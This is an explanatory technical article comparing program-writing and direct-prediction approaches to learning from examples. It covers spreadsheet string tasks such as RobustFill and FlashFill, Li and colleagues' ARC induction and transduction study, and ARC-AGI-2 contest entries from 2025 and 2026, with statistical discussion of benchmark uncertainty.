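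The number of wrong examples a task can tolerate depends on how many examples distinguish the correct program from its closest competitor. On a public set of string tasks with three examples each, one deliberately chosen error made 1 of 79 tasks fail, and two errors made all 79 fail. With five examples each, two errors made none of 66 tasks fail, and three made them all fail. The wrong program fits better than the correct one once most of the examples are altered.

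Si and Zhang also gave language models 20 tasks in which just one example distinguished the right rule from a rival, and then changed that example. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each fell from 100% to 0%. This is weak evidence about the models, because after the change the rival rule fits every example and the intended one does not. If a user typed "(123), Frank" as the output for "Frank Lee (123)", anyone would conclude that the rule takes whatever follows the last space. No method can recover the intended rule from such examples alone, so the user has to give more of them or check the result.

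### How much the real benchmarks can show

Few of these results come from tasks that real users had, because there are few such tasks to test on. The 92% is a share of 205 tasks, which makes it 189 successes. An interval that would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples is the Wilson interval

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with p = 189/205, n = 205 and z = 1.96. This gives 87.7% to 95.1%. The next table does the same for other results on tasks that people wrote or collected.

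| Tasks | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 205 spreadsheet tasks | RobustFill solved 92% | 88% to 95% |
| 238 spreadsheet tasks | R3NN solved 38% | 32% to 45% |
| 36 Karel exercises | Network trained on varied grids solved 19% | 10% to 35% |
| 36 Karel exercises | Network trained on original grids solved 11% | 4% to 25% |
| 108 string tasks from the SyGuS 2018 competition | Handa and Rinard's system solved 59% | 50% to 68% |
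| 325 string tasks from the Playgol collection | Si and Zhang's language could express a solution to 43% | 38% to 49% |

The two Karel intervals overlap so much that the difference between 4 and 7 solved exercises is weak evidence. The SyGuS interval is too narrow because the 108 tasks are 27 problems, each in four versions that differ mainly in the number of rows. Treating the result as 16 of 27 problems widens the interval to between 41% and 75%. Small differences on the 205 spreadsheet tasks are also uncertain. Distinguishing a true rate of 92% from one of 89% would take more than 700 tasks per system if the systems ran on separate samples. Running both on the same tasks helps, since only the tasks on which they differ then count, but 3 percentage points on this set is only about six tasks.

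The intervals also assume that the tasks are a random sample of what users want, and that nobody designed the system around them. Si and Zhang's work shows how much the second assumption can matter. They extended their string language until it solved all 79 usable tasks among the first 80 SyGuS files, then froze it and tried the next 30 files, of which it solved 6. The files were in sorted order, so the later ones may be of harder kinds, but a score on tasks that shaped a system is a poor predictor of its score on other tasks. FlashFill's 92% has this problem because its developers worked from the same 205 tasks, and its 33% on Microsoft's PROSE tasks suggests that the effect is large. RobustFill's network never trained on the 205 tasks, but its language includes `GetSpan`, which about a fifth of them need, so its 92% may also partly reflect choices made with the test set in mind.

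## Programs and direct answers compared on the same tasks

An unusual test set distorts a comparison less when both systems attempt the same tasks. A fair comparison of the two methods also needs the same training data and nearly the same network for both, or a higher score may only reflect a better network. Devlin and colleagues ran such a test on spreadsheet tasks in 2017, and the network that wrote programs did much better than the one that gave answers directly. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Li and colleagues ran one on ARC puzzles. Neither method was clearly better, and each solved puzzles that the other missed.

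### Spreadsheet tasks

Devlin and colleagues built a direct predictor with as few changes as possible to their program-writing network. They kept the Attention-A design but had the decoder write the characters of the new output instead of program tokens, and they added an LSTM to read the new input. In the name task, the decoder can attend to "Macklin, Doug" for the format and to "Steve P. Green (9)" for the letters. Both networks had the same layer sizes and were trained in the same way on the same generated pairs.

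When a task counted as solved only if all six held-out outputs were correct, the program writer solved 81% of the 205 tasks (about 166) with a beam size of 100, and the direct predictor solved 53% (about 109). The difference is too large to be chance. However, when the program writer kept only its most probable program, it did about as well as the direct predictor. Its gain therefore came from running a hundred candidates on the four observed rows and discarding those that failed. The direct predictor had a beam size of 3, and a larger beam did not help because the system cannot check predicted outputs.

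When the two methods score equally, the program writer is more useful because the system can detect its failures. About half of its first programs fail on the observed rows, and the system can then leave the column empty. The direct predictor is wrong about as often but fills in the column anyway.

Requiring all six outputs is hard on a system that treats each row separately. Devlin and colleagues therefore also counted single outputs. If a system gets cₜ of the six outputs right in task t, and there are N tasks, its score on this measure is

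per-output accuracy = (1/N) Σₜ cₜ / 6

Generalisation accuracy counts a task only if all its outputs are correct, whereas a task with five of six outputs correct scores 5/6 on the per-output measure. The program writer leads by 28 points on generalisation accuracy but by only about 10 on the per-output measure. The direct predictor got some but not all of the outputs right in 33% of tasks, compared with fewer than 10% for the program writer. A program applies one rule to every row, so it tends to get either all the outputs right or all of them wrong.

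These figures also show that the direct predictor's errors cluster in certain tasks. The program writer's per-output accuracy must lie between 81% and about 89%, since fewer than 10% of tasks can add to the 81%, each by at most 5/6 of a task. The direct predictor's is therefore between 71% and 79%. If its errors were independent from row to row, it would get all six outputs right in only 13% to 24% of tasks. It did so in 53%, because it gets every row right on many tasks and makes repeated errors on others.

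Devlin and colleagues favour the all-output measure for filling a whole column at once, because the user wants to trust every row. A column that is three quarters right may be worse than an empty one, since someone has to find the bad cells. The per-output measure fits better when a user accepts or rejects suggestions one cell at a time, and direct prediction does less badly on it.

Both networks trained on examples generated from RobustFill's domain-specific language, which suits the spreadsheet tasks well, so the comparison did not test direct prediction without such a language.

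### ARC puzzles

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One writes a Python function that solves the puzzle, which they call induction, and the other predicts the output grid directly, which they call transduction. To make the training puzzles, they started from 100 hand-written programs, each with an English description, a function that transforms a grid, and a function that generates suitable input grids. Language models then recombined these programs into 100,000 new puzzles.

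The comparison used the 400 public validation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, with two answers allowed per puzzle. The program-writing model sampled 2,048 programs and kept those that reproduced the example pairs. The direct-prediction model used beam search with a beam width of 20. The combined system used a program if any fitted the examples and otherwise used the directly predicted grid. This fallback is possible only because programs can be checked against the examples.

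| Who wrote the puzzle descriptions | Programs | Predicted grids | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |

Direct prediction leads in the upper row and programs lead in the lower one, so the ranking depends on the quality of the training puzzles. The combined system does much better than either method in both rows. In the lower row, the two methods can both have solved at most about 7.6% of the puzzles (18.8 + 15.3 − 26.5), which is fewer than half of the puzzles that either one solved.

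Li and colleagues trained many copies of each kind of network, because even networks that differ only in their random starting parameters solve somewhat different puzzles. Networks of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, but program writers and direct predictors did not tend to solve the same ones as each other. On ConceptARC, a separate set of puzzles sorted by concept, the program writer did best at counting. The direct predictor did best at judgements that are easy to see but awkward to code, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

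This may explain much of the disagreement with RobustFill. Most spreadsheet edits follow an exact rule that a short program can express, and the RobustFill language included the functions those edits needed, so a direct predictor has little to add there. ARC mixes such rules with rules that depend on perception.

Li and colleagues then trained on 400,000 puzzles and used more computation on each test puzzle. They trained the direct predictor further on that puzzle's examples (test-time training) and re-ranked its candidate grids, favoring those to which it assigned high probability in several altered copies of the puzzle.

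| System | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Programs, 20,000 samples, most common output | 38.0% |
| Predicted grids | 29.1% |
| Predicted grids with re-ranking | 35.25% |
| Predicted grids with test-time training | 39.25% |
| Predicted grids with both | 43.0% |
| Programs first, then predicted grids with both | 56.75% |

The average person scores 60.2% on these puzzles. Programs score nine points higher than plain direct prediction and five points lower than the improved version, so the ranking again depends on something other than the method, here the effort spent on each test puzzle.

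Reducing computation hurt programs far more than direct prediction. To fit the limits of the computer used for the ARC competition's hidden test, Li and colleagues dropped test-time training, cut the beam width to 3 and sampled only a few hundred programs. On the hidden puzzles, direct prediction scored 18%, programs 4% and the combination 19%.

A little arithmetic shows why sampling is so sensitive. If each sampled program is right with probability p, the chance that k samples include at least one right program is

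1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independently sampled program has a 0.1% chance of being correct, the probability that at least one is correct is 33% with 400 samples and practically 100% with 20,000. If each has a 1% chance, the probability is already 98% with 400 samples. A small sample budget therefore hurts a weak program writer much more than a strong one.

Another group's better test-time training raised the combined score on the public puzzles from 56.75% to 61.9%. Without Li and colleagues' two models, that group scored 47.1%. ARC Prize (2024) reports that researchers from MIT and Cornell scored 47.5% on the hidden semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize also gave its first prize to the paper by Li and colleagues.

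Li and colleagues were surprised that the two methods solved different puzzles. In theory, a large enough Transformer with unlimited training puzzles should learn to predict the output of any program it could write, so both kinds of network should solve the same puzzles. The gap they measured may therefore be specific to small models with limited training. They also doubted that better program search, or more data for direct predictors, would bring much more progress, and called for systems that interleave the two kinds of reasoning.

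### The ARC-AGI-2 contest in 2025

The yearly ARC Prize contest on Kaggle allows any method but gives every entrant the same hardware and time limit. A solver has at most 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors, without internet access, to attempt 240 hidden puzzles, which works out to 12 processor-minutes per puzzle. The leaderboard shown during the contest uses 120 "semi-private" puzzles, and the final ranking uses the other 120, the "private" ones. Another 120 evaluation puzzles are public, along with their answers.

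The 2025 winner, NVARC, predicts grids. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of NVIDIA built it around a language model with 4 billion parameters. It scored 24.03%, and *ARC Prize 2025* puts its cost at $0.20 per task. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, the system trains a small set of extra parameters for each puzzle on 128 altered copies of the examples. It then generates the test grid in 16 rotated, reflected and recoloured versions. In each version, a search keeps every partial grid whose probability stays above 0.2. At most four finished grids can survive per version, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. The system ranks the survivors by how often the search found them and by the probability the model assigns them in eight fresh versions.

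This ranking is the closest a direct predictor comes to RobustFill's test on the observed rows. Like voting over altered copies, it can't detect a wrong rule that the network applies consistently.

Systems that write programs did badly on ARC-AGI-2 that year. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, by Trelis, describes three months of work that ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private puzzles, or two out of 120. The project extended SOAR, a system that fine-tunes a language model on its own attempts to find programs. SOAR had scored 52% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize.

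Barbadillo (2025, *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*) trained a network on failed programs during the test. A program that produces the wrong grids for one puzzle correctly solves a puzzle with those grids as its outputs, so the network can learn from it. This beat plain sampling with the same number of attempts, but the system solved none of the private puzzles. Both results fit a low chance of success per attempt and a small number of attempts.

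### The entries of 2026

A year later, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private puzzles, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Four teams passed 85%, the target that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set for this last year of the contest. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes how the winning system works, so the top score is not evidence for either method. The winning solutions are open source, so anyone can read the code to find out how the system works.

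*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents, all running on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each write and test programs in their own workspace. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. The system mainly writes programs, but some of the final grids may be partly direct predictions because of the refiner's revisions. The model was too large for the contest computer, so Frieder removed some of its parts, stored many of the remaining parameters in three bits each and retrained it to make up for the lost precision. One of the two chosen submissions used parameters trained further by reinforcement learning.

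*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports three solvers on the same hardware, and they run from pure grid prediction to heavy use of programs:

- **NVARC's grid model.** Four runs of the released model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private puzzles. Further training on 1,920 records of real puzzles, together with better scheduling, raised the average to 33.06%. Training on 95,993 generated puzzles brought no improvement over the version trained on real ones.
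- **Qwen3.8-27B.** This model reasons at length and then writes a grid. Afterwards it writes a Python program, which the system checks on the examples, and a program that passes makes a reliable second answer. The time limit leaves about 62,000 tokens per test input, enough for one long attempt but not for two. The score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly through changes in how the system ran the model.
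- **Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.** With a tool for checking programs, this larger model scored 56.67%.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which has no neural network. It uses evolutionary search to find the program that best compresses the examples, weighing the program's complexity against its errors. Hand-written pattern matchers guide the search, using concepts such as movement and counting. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles (13.33%), using 30 seconds of CPU time and $0.000035 per puzzle.

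Case and Danger call AlexNot's 13.33% comparable to the top three private scores of 2025. The comparison may overstate AlexNot's performance, because solver designers can study the public puzzles. They also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which they present as evidence that the two approaches work better together. NVARC's released model averages 28.96% alone, so the combination gained about 2.6 points, or three puzzles out of 120. Repeated runs of the same NVARC configuration vary with a standard deviation of about two points, so one run isn't enough to tell whether the gain is real.

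| Entry | How it answers | Score | Puzzles | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Programs, no network | 13.33% | Public | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | Grids | 24.03% | Private | $0.20 per puzzle |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Both | 31.53% | Leaderboard | Contest limit |
| NVARC's model, trained further | Grids | 33.06% | Semi-private | Contest limit |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Grids, with a program as second answer | 44.03% | Semi-private | Contest limit |
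| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with program checks | Model with a program-checking tool | 56.67% | Semi-private | Contest limit |
| Frieder | Programs, then a refiner | 87.22% | Leaderboard | Contest limit |
| Chen, 2026 winner | Not described | 91.25% | Private | Contest limit |

AlexNot costs less than 1/5,000 as much per puzzle as NVARC. The contest limit is also modest, worth $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

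Solvers outside the contest can use closed models and spend more. Poetiq's system has GPT-5.2 write code for each puzzle, runs and repairs the code, and merges several independent runs, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* describes a solver that combines programs with other kinds of answers and uses a judge to choose among them. In that solver's official test, OpenAI's privacy settings disabled tool calls, so the model had to write each program in one attempt and could not correct it after running it.

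### How much of the gain belongs to the method

The table seems to favour programs, since the best solver whose method is known writes them and the pure grid predictors are well behind, but the solvers also use different models. NVARC's model has 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion according to one of the papers that use it and 176 billion according to the other.

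Two comparisons each hold the model fixed and show how much scores depend on other choices. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* cites ARC Prize's own measurements of Qwen3.8-27B without the contest's time limit. The model scored 22.8% when set to reason briefly and 42.4% when set to reason at length, a gain of almost 20 points from test-time computation alone. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next appears twice in the table, at 56.67% and 87.22%. Both entries had the same hardware limit and a way to check programs. The 30-point difference comes from how the agents work, how each team compressed and trained the model, and how fast it runs. Frieder also credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

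Pretraining matters at least as much. Neither method is strong among systems that learn only from ARC data or use no learning. AlexNot's programs solve 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, mvakde's small Transformer solves 7% by predicting grids, and the Tiny Recursive Model solves 7.8%. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, higher than NVARC's much larger model. He does not say what data it trained on or whether it writes programs, but its size shows that a score in that range doesn't require a general-purpose language model.

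The strongest general-purpose models do well without any solver built around them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. These scores are slightly above the contest winner's, but the models ran without the contest's limits. If tool calls were still off in the official tests of OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 reached its score without running any code.

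That would not make GPT-6.2 a direct predictor in RobustFill's sense, because a reasoning model can write out a rule before it answers, apply it to the example grids, and try another rule if the results don't match. This is a version of the check that gave RobustFill's program-writing network its 28-point lead, except that the reasoning model carries out the rule itself and can make mistakes that an interpreter would not. It also comes close to the interleaving of the two methods that Li and colleagues asked for.

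The evidence fits the explanation that programs help by making wrong guesses detectable. They help a lot when a system's first guess is often wrong but a correct one turns up within the budget, as with RobustFill's hundred candidates. The help is small when correct programs are too rare to turn up, as in the 2025 contest, and should also be small when the first guess is nearly always right. No entry in the table tests this explanation directly, because none compares the same model with and without an interpreter using the same amount of computation.

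Computing time also matters for a spreadsheet. RobustFill took about 0.3 seconds per task on one graphics processor, while a contest entry may use 12 minutes of processor time per puzzle, 2,400 times as long. A small network that writes a short program could still be the sensible choice for a column of names, even though much larger systems now solve much harder puzzles.
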